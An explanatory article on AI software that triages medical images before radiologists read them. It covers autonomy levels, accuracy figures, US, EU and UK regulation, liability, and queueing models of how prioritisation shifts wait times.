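# AI systems that triage medical images before a radiologist reads them: limits on autonomous action, suspension and human fallback

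## What do these systems do before a radiologist looks at a scan?

AI triage systems in radiology analyse medical images before they are opened by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting them. They are mainly used to find the few urgent scans in a long queue. Newer systems also draft the report, and some designs would let software report a scan as normal without a radiologist. Radiology has more AI products than any other branch of medicine. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, and according to Knowable Magazine about three-quarters of them were for radiology.

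Software described as "triage" varies widely in what it is allowed to do, and the consequences of an error depend on where the output goes and who sees it next. A false alert about a suspected bleed takes perhaps a minute of a radiologist's time, while a false "normal" sent straight to the family doctor may go undiscovered for months.

### From scanner to signed report

A referring doctor, such as an emergency physician whose patient has severe abdominal pain, orders a CT scan, which uses X-rays to build cross-sectional pictures of the body. A radiographer performs the scan, and the scanner sends the images to an archive, usually called the PACS (picture archiving and communication system). All the images from one examination make up a study, which joins the worklist, the queue of studies waiting for a radiologist. Without AI, the worklist runs roughly in order of arrival, with studies that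 the referring doctor marked as urgent ahead of the rest. A radiologist opens the images, compares them with earlier ones, dictates a report and signs it. The report enters the patient's record, and the referring doctor acts on it.

These systems analyse a scan after it reaches the image archive and before a radiologist reads it. Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells software that detects aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery that can kill within hours. The software collects the images, removes the patient's identity, uploads them to a cloud server, analyses them and sends a notification to a desktop application if it detects a possible tear. This process took 10.7 seconds on average, according to the FDA's clearance summary (2025). Software tests don't measure how soon someone then opens the scan, which depends on the staff on shift.

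### Five levels of action

The mildest thing the software can do is flag a scan by posting a notice beside the queue, without changing the order. If the flag is false, the radiologist opens the images and sees no abnormality. If the software misses a real abnormality, a radiologist still reads the scan in its normal turn. Either error is easy to undo, although a stream of false flags takes attention away from other patients.

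Reordering goes a step further by moving the suspect study up the worklist. This is prioritisation in the strict sense, and a radiologist still reads every study. The studies it passes wait longer, even though vendors often stress that their products never move a study down, a point the FDA summary also makes about Aidoc's detector. A radiologist will spot a wrongly promoted study on opening it. An urgent study that the software failed to promote is harder to catch, because nobody looks at it until its turn comes, unless the referring doctor telephones. Staff can restore the original order at any time, but this doesn't undo delays that have already occurred.

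Some systems draft the report before the radiologist reads the study, so the AI's output becomes part of the diagnosis itself. The radiologist then edits the draft and signs it. A wrong draft may leave out a tumour or describe one that isn't there. The only dependable check is the radiologist, who has just read the draft and may be inclined to accept it (automation bias). The radiologist can correct an error by editing the draft before signing, but after that it stays in the record under a doctor's name until someone notices it and issues a correction.

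In an autonomous normal report, the AI reports the study as normal and no radiologist reads the images. The error that matters here is a missed finding that should have changed the patient's care. The referring doctor might question the report if the symptoms don't fit, or a later scan or an audit of a sample of reports might expose the miss. The hospital can then correct the report, but the patient's care has already been delayed.

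People sometimes confuse this level with less autonomous ways of filtering out normal scans. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes interviews with 18 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya who imagined AI filtering out normal X-rays to clear backlogs. In one version, junior radiologists would then verify the filtered studies, which distributes the work but still has a human look at each image.

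At the fifth level, the software is an agent that chooses and carries out a series of actions in hospital software, such as looking up earlier results, booking a follow-up scan or writing an entry in the record. An error in one step can cause errors in later ones. If the agent opens the wrong patient's history, the follow-up it arranges will be wrong too, and each entry will look orderly to the nurse or clerk who reads it later. Who could catch the error depends on which entries the hospital sends to staff for review. Staff can correct the record, but by then a colleague may have cancelled an appointment or changed a prescription because of it.

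These levels describe actions, and one product can perform several of them. The same image model could flag a study in one hospital and feed a draft report in another, with quite different consequences even if its accuracy is identical. Each action therefore needs separate permission, and a hospital's approval of a product for flagging does not cover reporting.

### How to read the accuracy figures

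Most image models give each study a score. The software treats a study as abnormal if its score is above a cut-off called the operating point. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more missed findings.

Sensitivity is how often the software flags a study that has the finding, and specificity is how often it leaves a study without the finding unflagged. A radiologist looking at a flagged study wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged studies that have the finding. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged studies that don't have it. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the software and the kind of patient, while the predictive values also depend on how common the finding is.

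The FDA summary for Aidoc's dissection detector gives a sensitivity of 92.7%, a specificity of 92.8% and a positive predictive value of 24.7%. Together, these figures imply that about 25 in every 1,000 studies show a dissection. The table applies that rate to the default operating point and to the most sensitive and most specific of the summary's four alternatives, with counts rounded to whole studies.

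| Operating point | Sensitivity / specificity | Dissections flagged | Dissections missed | False alarms | Correctly unflagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 95.6% / 88.2% | 24 | 1 | 115 | 860 | about 1 in 6 |
| Default | 92.7% / 92.8% | 23 | 2 | 70 | 905 | about 1 in 4 |
| Most specific | 86.3% / 97.7% | 22 | 3 | 22 | 953 | about 1 in 2 |

The bottom row has 93 fewer false alarms than the top row but leaves about two more dissections unflagged. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the level of action. If the software only flags studies, a radiologist will still read those two. If no human read the unflagged studies, those two patients would receive a normal report despite having a torn aorta.

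In the test set behind these figures, 205 of the 509 cases (about 40%) had a dissection, a far higher rate than in routine work. Regulatory studies include extra positive cases so that they have enough to measure sensitivity. Roughly nine in ten flags would be correct in such a sample, compared with one in four at the rate used in the table, even though the software is the same. Buyers should therefore ask what rate of disease a predictive value assumes.

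The negative predictive value is even easier to misread. It is 99.8% here, but a program that never flagged anything would score 97.5%, because 97.5% of the studies have no dissection. The figure also covers only dissection, so a scan with an obvious lung cancer and an intact aorta counts as a correct negative. However accurate a triage detector is, a scan it doesn't flag may still be abnormal.

### From one finding to many

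The dissection detector is a single-finding detector, the oldest type of product. A hospital that wanted wide coverage had to buy many. Since late 2025 vendors have released models that check one scan for many findings at once. These are usually built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that the developer adapts to particular tasks.

The FDA has cleared three triage devices from a2z Radiology AI in about a year, covering 26 findings in total. The first checks CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for seven urgent conditions in one pass and moves suspected emergencies to the top of the worklist (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*, 2025). The second, a2z-Abdo-Triage, added ten findings, including appendicitis and injuries to the liver, spleen and kidney (Hall, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic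 CT*, 2026). The third, a2z-Omni-Triage, followed in November with nine more, including bowel perforation and large aortic aneurysms (Hall, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, 2026). Each device's findings had their own definitions and performance testing, according to a2z Radiology AI (2026).

Aidoc's rival product covers 11 findings in the same part of the body. The FDA (2026) summary reports tests on 280 scans per finding, about half of them positive, from six US sites. Sensitivity ranged from 94% for obstructing kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injuries, and specificity ranged from 95.7% to 99.3%.

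Each of those specificities is high, but the false alarms add up across the 11 conditions. If the published rates hold, the share of studies with none of the conditions that still get at least one false flag depends on how the errors overlap. It would be about 27% if no two false alarms fell on the same study, 24% if the errors were independent, and about 4% if they overlapped as much as possible. The true figure for a given hospital could lie anywhere in that range, and it determines how much the person who receives a flag can rely on it. A hospital considering such a product should measure false flags per study during a trial rather than rely on the rates for single findings.

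Vendors are also hard to compare because a model's scores depend on its operating point. For small bowel obstruction, the extract of a2z's first clearance published by Innolitics (2025) gives a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 98.1% on 675 cases. Aidoc's model scored 95.5% and 96.0% at its default setting, but 90.3% and 99.2% at one of its stricter operating points, which removes most of its lead in sensitivity. The two companies also tested on different scans, so the figures don't show which product is better.

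### Software that writes reports, and software that acts

Report-writing models turn image findings into text. One current example, a2z-Drafter, received European certification in November 2026. It checks CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis for 182 findings and gives each a priority category. According to a2z Radiology AI, it produces a structured list that the hospital's own reporting system can use to prepare draft text. The list can also be used to reorder the worklist, so the product covers the first three levels. The company says the physician reviews the complete study independently and remains responsible for the diagnosis. Aidoc's chest X-ray system, First Read, is designed to generate the report text itself.

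Agents add a controlling layer on top of such models, usually a language model (AI that reads and writes text). *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example from imaging. A model that interprets a scan or writes a report does one task. An agent may also run a separate detection model, retrieve the patient's record and clinical guidance, and combine the results over several steps. The review provisionally included 557 studies of medical agents. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, stored data and small panels of experts. Because the studies also examined safety and the effect on clinical work less consistently than accuracy, together they give little support for letting an agent write to a live record.

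### What hospitals use in late 2026

Flagging and reordering are in routine use. Aidoc (2026) claims that its platform supports decisions in nearly 2,000 hospitals and has analysed more than 120 million patient cases. These are the vendor's own numbers and cover more than triage, but the practice would still be common even if the true figures were much lower. The newer multi-finding models are at an earlier stage. SimonMed, a US chain with more than 180 outpatient imaging centres, announced in December that a2z's triage was already running on its live CT studies and would extend to all its CT sites. Most outpatient scans are not marked as urgent, so an unexpected emergency can sit in the queue for a long time.

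Drafting tools have reached the market more recently. Hospitals in the European Union can buy a2z-Drafter, but a2z Radiology AI says the product lacks FDA clearance and is not for sale in the United States. In June, the FDA gave First Read a designation meant to speed its development and review, but this does not permit its sale.

No product described here reports a scan as normal on its own. Aidoc's and a2z's triage devices and a2z-Drafter all leave the full images for a clinician to read. The case for this level of autonomy rests on studies of particular examinations, mainly chest X-rays and screening mammograms, where normal results are common.

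Vendors have begun to mention AI agents in their product descriptions. In *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), the imaging company Qure.ai says that it combines image models, language models and AI agents, and that its qTrack software supports follow-up care with clinicians overseeing every step. This claim describes the design and doesn't include an error rate for the agents' actions, so it gives hospitals no basis yet for treating this level as routine.

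## What does the law allow, and who answers for a mistake?

Two sets of rules decide whether a hospital may use one of these systems. Device law requires a regulator or an approved independent body to check the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale. Rules on medical practice cover its use in the hospital, including who may report a scan and how a national screening programme reads its images. A product can satisfy device law and still be unusable in a particular country. This is the current problem in Europe with systems that report scans as normal without a radiologist.

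### Triage software in the United States

The FDA classifies triage software as a separate type of device under section 892.2080 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. By that section's definition, the software analyses images and notifies designated clinicians that a time-sensitive study is waiting. It does not mark or highlight any part of the image or remove studies from the reading queue. The usual standard of care remains the default for every study.

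The ban on marking images separates triage from diagnosis. A circle around a shadow helps the radiologist interpret the image. The FDA regulates software that draws such circles under other classes, and its manufacturer has to show that clinicians read better with it. Manufacturers of triage software have to show "effective triage" instead, for example a shorter time to review.

Manufacturers can meet this requirement without observing a radiologist at work. In 2023 the FDA cleared Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, which checks brain CT scans for four kinds of bleeding. To show effective triage, the company timed the software on 277 scans with bleeding and reported a turnaround of 81.6 seconds. The FDA accepted this as equivalent to the time published for a similar product already on the market.

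Under the indications for use in the same clearance, clinicians may not rely on the software's results alone for a decision or use them to rule out a finding. The software missed some bleeds in the company's tests, where its sensitivity ranged from 82.4% to 98.0% depending on the type of bleeding, the thickness of the CT slices and the operating point. Sensitivity was lowest for bleeding between the skull and the brain on scans with thicker slices, where the software failed to flag about 18 in every 100 scans with such a bleed. At the same operating point, it missed about 9 in 100 on thinner slices, although the two sets of scans also differed in other ways. Newer products may do better, but a hospital that changes its scanning protocol should not assume that the published sensitivity still holds.

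The indications also limit the product to patients aged 22 or over and to brain scans without contrast dye. If staff treated unflagged scans as cleared, they would be using a triage device to report scans autonomously, and nobody had tested it for that use.

In the US, a company could not market autonomous normal reporting as a triage device. The classes for software that marks or characterises abnormalities don't fit either, because their definitions also preserve the clinician's own review. But US law does not rule out autonomous diagnosis. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which reads retinal images for diabetic eye disease in primary care with no clinician interpreting the result, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. IDx-DR used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. Autonomous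 normal reporting would probably need that route or a more demanding one.

### What a breakthrough designation permits

Aidoc announced an FDA breakthrough designation for its report-drafting software, First Read, in June 2026, and Harrison.ai announced one for its own report-drafting software in November 2026. Harrison.ai's software drafts a report from the current image, earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports.

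Under the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, the manufacturer of a designated device can discuss problems with the agency's experts as they arise and can expect a prioritised review. It must still supply the evidence, and the FDA can refuse to authorise the device. Both Aidoc (2026) and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) state that the products are for investigational use only and have no clearance or approval. A US hospital might take part in a study of either product, but it cannot buy them for routine reporting.

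Aidoc's FDA designation also covers only four life-threatening findings, while its product, First Read, analyses chest X-rays broadly. A hospital manager who hears that the FDA has recognised an AI system for drafting chest X-ray reports could easily think the recognition covers the whole draft.

Most designated devices have not reached the market. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in its blog post *Breakthrough Devices Around the World* (2026) that "only a small percentage" have, and Harrison.ai puts the share at 16%. Harrison.ai has an interest in citing that figure, since it has obtained clearance for two of its own four designated products. The total presumably includes devices designated too recently to have finished the process, so the 16% is not a success rate. Even so, a hospital shouldn't plan its staffing around a product that has been designated but not cleared.

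### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. The agency states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no evidence requirements for future applications. Comments closed on 19 October. The law firm Covington wrote in its briefing, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

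The paper is mostly about draft reports and agents. A detector that turns an image into a score and a flag generates no new content, so most triage products probably fall outside its scope.

The FDA proposes to judge risk on a grid. One axis ranks what the software does in four steps, which Lenz (2026) lists in *Regulating a Moving Target* as non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The other axis ranks the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes some of the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep infection ranks as lower risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own, because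 an error in the stroke treatment does far more harm.

A draft radiology report's position on the grid would depend partly on its wording. A draft that describes a lung nodule gives information, whereas one that also recommends a CT scan within two weeks comes closer to directing an action. The FDA suggests that the difference may be a continuum, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also asks whether risk changes when the user is a generalist rather than a specialist. A family doctor who receives a normal report usually can't check it against the images, as a radiologist can.

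Manufacturers can't yet work out from the grid what they have to do. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would require for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

The FDA is considering a way to test generative AI devices that is modelled on how doctors qualify. Generative software can have such varied inputs and outputs that the usual method of testing a representative sample may be impractical. The agency would instead test a set of competencies. It would test the finished product "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*), so a good score for the underlying foundation model would not be enough. Testing the finished product is sensible for report drafting, where the instructions given to the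 model and the earlier reports it can retrieve may change the text as much as the model does.

The assessment would begin with benchmarks, which are standard tests done outside patient care, and continue with what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. This could be a test on stored patient data, a silent trial, a clinician review of the software's outputs or a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

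The FDA has not yet decided what the results should be compared with. It mentions a panel of qualified clinicians and a median clinician in practice. It also distinguishes between a clinician working with the device and the device working alone, Digital Health Insights reports. For a draft report, it is useful to compare radiologists with and without the draft, because they may correct its errors or adopt them. For an autonomous normal report, the relevant measure is how often the software itself misses an abnormality, because no radiologist reviews the report.

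The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring might include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs and watching for drift. Innolitics favours the exchange, arguing that a study before sale measures one version of the software on one population, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would also save money before launch. Lenz doubts that much will change, because the FDA has offered similar exchanges in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

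Accepting more uncertainty at launch in exchange for later monitoring is easier to defend when errors come to light quickly. It is therefore easier to defend for AI that drafts reports than for AI that issues normal reports autonomously. When no human reads the scans, monitoring will find missed cancers early only if someone checks a sample of the images.

Monitoring would also have to detect changes that the manufacturer didn't make. If a drafting product runs on another company's language model, an update to that model could suddenly alter the reports. The FDA expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished product, and it asked for views on contracts and technical controls that would reveal such updates.

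The FDA proposes no separate rules for agents, but it asks whether they need extra checks because they use outside tools and leave less opportunity for human review. The abilities it might test include planning within safe limits, recognising when a tool has failed and stopping for a human before an irreversible action. However, Covington notes that some agents may not be subject to device regulation. An agent that only books follow-up scans might fall outside it because it makes no diagnosis, yet it could seriously harm a patient by cancelling the wrong appointment. Hospitals would then have to set limits on the agent's actions themselves, without FDA review.

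### European certificates and national permission

In the European Union, two companies hold certificates for software that reports normal studies without a radiologist. Oxipit received the first one for chest X-rays, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). Vara, a Berlin company, announced one for screening mammograms in September 2026. Both products are in class IIb, the second-highest of the four main risk classes for medical devices. An independent organisation called a notified body assesses products in this class before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark that allows their sale. Vara has not said which notified body assessed its software.

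Vara describes its certified use as "autonomous triage", which could mislead readers used to the American meaning of triage. The AI itself reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers organised population screening and excludes women who have symptoms. It also depends partly on a monitoring system that returns a site to full radiologist reading if performance signals go outside their limits. The Next Web points out that the large study Vara cites in support tested radiologists reading with AI assistance, which differs from the certified use.

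A certificate allows a company to sell the product for a stated purpose. It does not override national guidelines or oblige a screening programme to change how it reads mammograms. European programmes generally have two readers for every mammogram, and some countries' guidelines bar autonomous triage. Vara says any rollout will follow national guidelines and each country's clinical readiness. The same software could therefore report normal mammograms without a radiologist in one country and only assist radiologists in another. A hospital considering such a product needs both the certificate, with its exact intended purpose, and the national programme's written permission for that use.

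Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use, override their output and stop them. AI in medical devices such as Vara's counts as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the requirement for this group until 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web.

Nobody yet knows how the oversight duty will apply to reports that no radiologist reads. An autonomous normal report could hardly comply if a person must check each result, but it could be lawful if people may oversee the system as a whole, by following its error rates and switching it off when necessary. Vara relies on this broader reading, claiming that its monitoring system provides the continuous human oversight that the Act will require. But the software it describes switches a site back automatically, which is a safeguard rather than human oversight. Even under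 the broader reading, a hospital would presumably need named staff who see the signals and have the authority to stop the system themselves.

### Why a human still signs in the United Kingdom

UK radiation safety law is a further obstacle to autonomous reporting, and a European certificate does not remove it. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R) set out who is responsible when a patient has an X-ray or CT scan, and require an identified referrer, practitioner and operator for every examination. Nash and colleagues read the rules as requiring a human operator to be the final signatory of the report, and concluded in April 2026 that autonomous reporting was therefore illegal in the UK.

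Part of the difficulty is that a report, under IR(ME)R, is a recorded clinical evaluation, which covers the outcome of the examination and its implications for the patient. Software that analyses only the image may get the outcome right but omit the implications. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request would know this, but an image model that returns "no abnormality" would not flag the possible need for CT unless the developer had also given it the clinical details and tested how it used them.

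This is an interpretation by clinicians and researchers. They base it on guidance from the Care Quality Commission, which oversees IR(ME)R, and cite no court decision. The rules concern ionising radiation, which MRI and ultrasound do not use, so a normal report on an MRI scan would raise different legal questions. But a hospital that ignored this interpretation for chest X-rays and mammograms would take a considerable legal risk.

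Nash and colleagues propose that regulators, professional bodies, companies and patients agree on safety thresholds and then amend IR(ME)R to allow reports without a human signature. Their main reason is the shortage of radiologists, which leaves patients waiting for results. The present requirement for a human reader does not protect patients while their X-rays are waiting to be read. Prioritisation could reduce some of the delay without any amendment.

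Data protection law is another constraint. According to Nash and colleagues, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people opt out of decisions that significantly affect them and are made solely by automated processing, including clinical diagnoses. They link to the EU text, so a UK hospital should check the current UK wording.

It is debatable whether a normal report is a decision in this sense. After a chest X-ray, the referring doctor usually decides what to do next, and the report is only one of the things they consider. In breast screening, a normal result usually closes the case until the next invitation without any further decision by a doctor, so the argument for a right to opt out is stronger. In either setting, an opt-out only works if the hospital keeps enough radiologists to read the scans of patients who use it.

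### Who is responsible for an error

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a radiologist has read the images. Nash and colleagues say that the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically hold the health professional who uses the device responsible for all resulting decisions. This arrangement works for a false alert, because the radiologist can dismiss it.

Responsibility for a delay is harder to assign. Suppose the software fails to flag a bleed and moves ten other studies ahead of it. The radiologist has not yet opened the scan, so a clause about the user's decisions hardly applies. The hospital chose to reorder the queue, and the manufacturer supplied a detector with a known miss rate. A patient harmed by the wait would probably have to show that the scan would have been read sooner without the software, which is difficult unless the hospital keeps a record of the original order.

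The radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report appears to be responsible for its mistakes, but it is harder to argue that a missed tumour is the radiologist's fault alone if the hospital raised its reading targets after installing the software. Vendors sell drafting software on the promise that it saves time, and part of any saving may come from less checking. Aidoc itself lists errors, inconsistencies and automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting.

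When an AI system reports an image as normal on its own, nobody signs the report, so the standard clause has no one to apply to. Nash and colleagues found no established framework for this case. Some people hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital, and Nash and colleagues expect the courts to clarify the question over time.

There are arguments for holding either the manufacturer or the hospital responsible for a mistake. The manufacturer trains the model, chooses what it treats as normal and controls the updates, while the hospital decides which patients and scanners to use it on and whether to keep using it. How much each controls varies by product. Vara's monitoring system sets each site's operating point, which helps determine how many cancers the software will miss there. A manufacturer with that much control has a weaker argument that only the hospital should be responsible.

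Regulatory approval does not decide who pays for a mistake. In its clearance letter to Annalise, the FDA states that it does not evaluate contract liability warranties. A hospital should therefore agree with the vendor, before the system goes live, on who covers a claim after a missed finding, a faulty update or a failure to send an alert. Such a contract divides the cost between the two, but it doesn't necessarily limit what an injured patient can claim from either.

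Courts will also need a standard for judging the software. A radiologist who misses a tumour is not automatically negligent, because competent radiologists miss some tumours too. Software could perform as well as the median clinician overall and still miss a large tumour that almost any radiologist would have seen. If the patient sued over that image, the manufacturer would cite the software's overall results in its defence. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how the FDA's idea of comparing devices with an average clinician would fit with legal liability. Average performance is a reasonable basis for approving a device, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular patient received acceptable care.

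### What radiologists and patients want

In an earlier appeal, radiology leaders asked for autonomous AI to be tested on varied data from several sites, put through a rigorous approval process and monitored after sale, possibly through independent registries, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI*. The FDA raised similar issues in its 2026 questions. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency asks whether independent third parties could run benchmarks and how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, hospitals and professional societies.

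The leaders wanted the interpreting physicians to monitor each algorithm in use, but an autonomous normal report has no interpreting physician. Nash and colleagues point out that the usual audits of disagreements between readers disappear for the same reason. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. This would restore some professional oversight, but a hospital should subtract the radiologists' time from the savings it expects.

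There is little evidence on patients' views. Nash and colleagues cite a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology and only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. Their reference is a 2023 article on patient perspectives in an American journal, and they do not say who answered the survey or how it described autonomy. It is plausible that fewer people endorse autonomous AI than support AI in radiology, but the 5% figure is too poorly documented to guide a hospital's decision.

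Their practical proposals don't depend on that figure. They want hospitals to label AI-generated reports, explain the software's benefits and limits, and tell patients who is responsible for the diagnosis and how to ask for a radiologist's opinion. In their proposed workflow for chest X-rays, the referring clinician can also request a radiologist's review. A doctor whose patient has worrying symptoms can then challenge a normal result, provided the label makes clear that no radiologist has seen the images.

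## Does moving urgent scans up the queue help patients, and whom does it delay?

Moving urgent scans up the queue doesn't increase the number of scans a radiologist can read in an hour, so if some patients wait less, others must wait longer. US regulators can clear triage software based on the software's own turnaround time, but a hospital also needs to know whether patients with flagged scans do better and how much longer other patients wait.

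### The worklist as a queue with two classes

In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA (2023) used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to compare two versions of the same worklist. In the first, the radiologist reads studies in order of arrival. In the second, the AI flags some studies, and the radiologist reads an unflagged study only when no flagged one is waiting.

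A hypothetical hospital receives 5 studies an hour, at random times, and has one radiologist who can read 6 an hour. Reads take 10 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are long. The radiologist is busy five-sixths of the time, but a queue still forms because studies sometimes arrive in bunches and some reads are long. Without AI, the mean wait is the busy share, 5/6, divided by the spare capacity of 1 study an hour, which gives 5/6 of an hour, or 50 minutes.

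Now suppose that 5% of the studies are urgent, and that the AI flags 10% of all studies and catches nine in ten of the urgent ones. Out of 1,000 studies, it flags 45 of the 50 urgent ones and 55 others. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give formulas for a radiologist who always finishes the current study before opening a flagged one. In this example they work out as follows:

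1. A new study first waits for any read in progress. There is a 5/6 chance that the radiologist is busy, and with exponential reading times an unfinished read has another 10 minutes to run on average, however long it has already taken. The expected wait is 5/6 × 10 = 8.3 minutes.
2. A flagged study also waits for the flagged studies ahead of it. Flagged studies take up 1/12 of the radiologist's time, so the mean wait is 8.3 ÷ (1 − 1/12) = 9.1 minutes.
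3. An unflagged study waits for everything already in the queue and for any flagged studies that arrive later and overtake it. Its mean wait is 9.1 divided by the share of time the radiologist is free, 1/6, which gives 54.5 minutes.

The average wait over all 1,000 studies is still 50 minutes. The 45 urgent patients with flagged scans wait about 41 minutes less, while the 5 whose scans the AI missed wait 4.5 minutes longer than they would without it. Across all 50 urgent patients, the mean wait falls to just under 14 minutes. If the queue behaves like the model, triage greatly shortens the average wait for urgent patients and slightly lengthens it for the others.

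Thompson and colleagues assumed that the radiologist stops reading an unflagged study as soon as a flagged one arrives. In the example, this would cut the wait for flagged studies to 0.9 minutes and raise the wait for unflagged studies to 55.5 minutes. The model includes no penalty for the interruption itself, although a radiologist who returns to a half-read scan may have to start again or may overlook something.

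Extra reading capacity would also help the missed patients. If the radiologist could read 7 studies an hour instead of 6, the mean wait for everyone would fall from 50 to 21 minutes, even without AI. Prioritisation would still give flagged patients a shorter wait, but the other 90% would wait much less with the extra capacity.

### Short queues leave little to gain

In the next table, only the number of arriving studies changes, while the radiologist and the 10% share of flagged studies stay the same. Mean waits are in minutes.

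| Studies arriving per hour | Without AI | Flagged | Unflagged | Saved by a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 9.1 | 54.5 | 40.9 |
| 5.5 | 110.0 | 10.1 | 121.1 | 99.9 |

At one study an hour, a flag saves about 18 seconds. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern with a more sensitive detector, which saved patients with the disease about 36 minutes when the radiologist was busy 80% of the time, but only a few minutes at 30%. The saving was also smaller with two radiologists on duty than with one.

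*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021) reports how long head CT scans waited at an academic medical centre that used Aidoc's detector for brain haemorrhage. Among outpatients, radiologists opened flagged scans after a median of 35 minutes and unflagged ones after 326. In the emergency department, the median was 14 minutes for flagged scans and 16 for unflagged ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Radiologists already opened emergency scans so quickly that a flag could hardly shorten the wait.

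The outpatient figures probably overstate the gain, because flagged scans moved ahead of unflagged ones and made them wait longer. The figures also rest on only 39 flagged scans. In the worked example, flagged studies wait 45 minutes less than unflagged ones but only 41 minutes less than they would without AI. A hospital would get a better estimate by comparing waits before and after installation, or between days with the software on and off.

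### Emergencies that the software cannot detect

So far, "urgent" has referred to scans showing the condition the AI detects. Real worklists also contain other emergencies, and moving flagged scans ahead may delay those patients. Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had measured this delay. They simulated a brain-imaging queue with one radiologist who was busy 80% of the time, and set the AI's baseline accuracy to the average for FDA-cleared detectors.

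The first simulation had a detector for large-vessel occlusion, a stroke in which a clot blocks a main artery supplying the brain, but none for subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain and its outer covering. Stroke patients waited less and haemorrhage patients waited longer. As the researchers lowered the detector's cut-off so that it flagged more scans, the time saved for stroke patients peaked at a false-positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, haemorrhage patients were delayed by less than about 15 minutes. Beyond it, false alarms held up the real strokes, so stroke patients saved less time, and the delay for haemorrhage patients grew to about 50 minutes.

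Adding a second detector, for subdural haemorrhage, meant that patients with that condition waited less time than they would have without AI, instead of more. It lengthened the stroke patients' waits only slightly. The researchers then added patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, another dangerous kind of bleeding around the brain, which neither detector targeted. These patients waited considerably longer than they would have without AI, although some benefited when the subdural detector flagged their scans by mistake.

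Buying more detectors therefore leaves fewer emergencies unflagged, but those still unflagged can wait longer. A hospital also has to decide how to order the flagged studies. In the simulations, ranking them by urgency generally saved more time for the most urgent condition than putting them all in a single class, but less time for the conditions ranked below it.

These are simulated results, and nobody has yet confirmed them in a department with several detectors. Mastrianni and colleagues say that real-world data supported the earlier single-detector model. Their software is free, so a hospital could enter its own arrival rates, reading times and case mix before buying another product. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* warns that some settings have no exact formula to check the simulation against, including departments with several radiologists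 who finish each read before starting the next.

### Brain haemorrhage and pulmonary embolism

Much of the evidence on brain haemorrhage concerns the time until a radiologist reads the scan. In an early three-month test, Arbabshirani and colleagues used a model to move 60 head CT scans from routine to urgent reading. The median time to diagnosis fell from 512 to 19 minutes, but the researchers recorded no patient outcomes, according to *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU*. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, still cites these figures as evidence of benefit. They come from a routine list with a wait of more than eight hours, where moving a scan to the front can save the most time.

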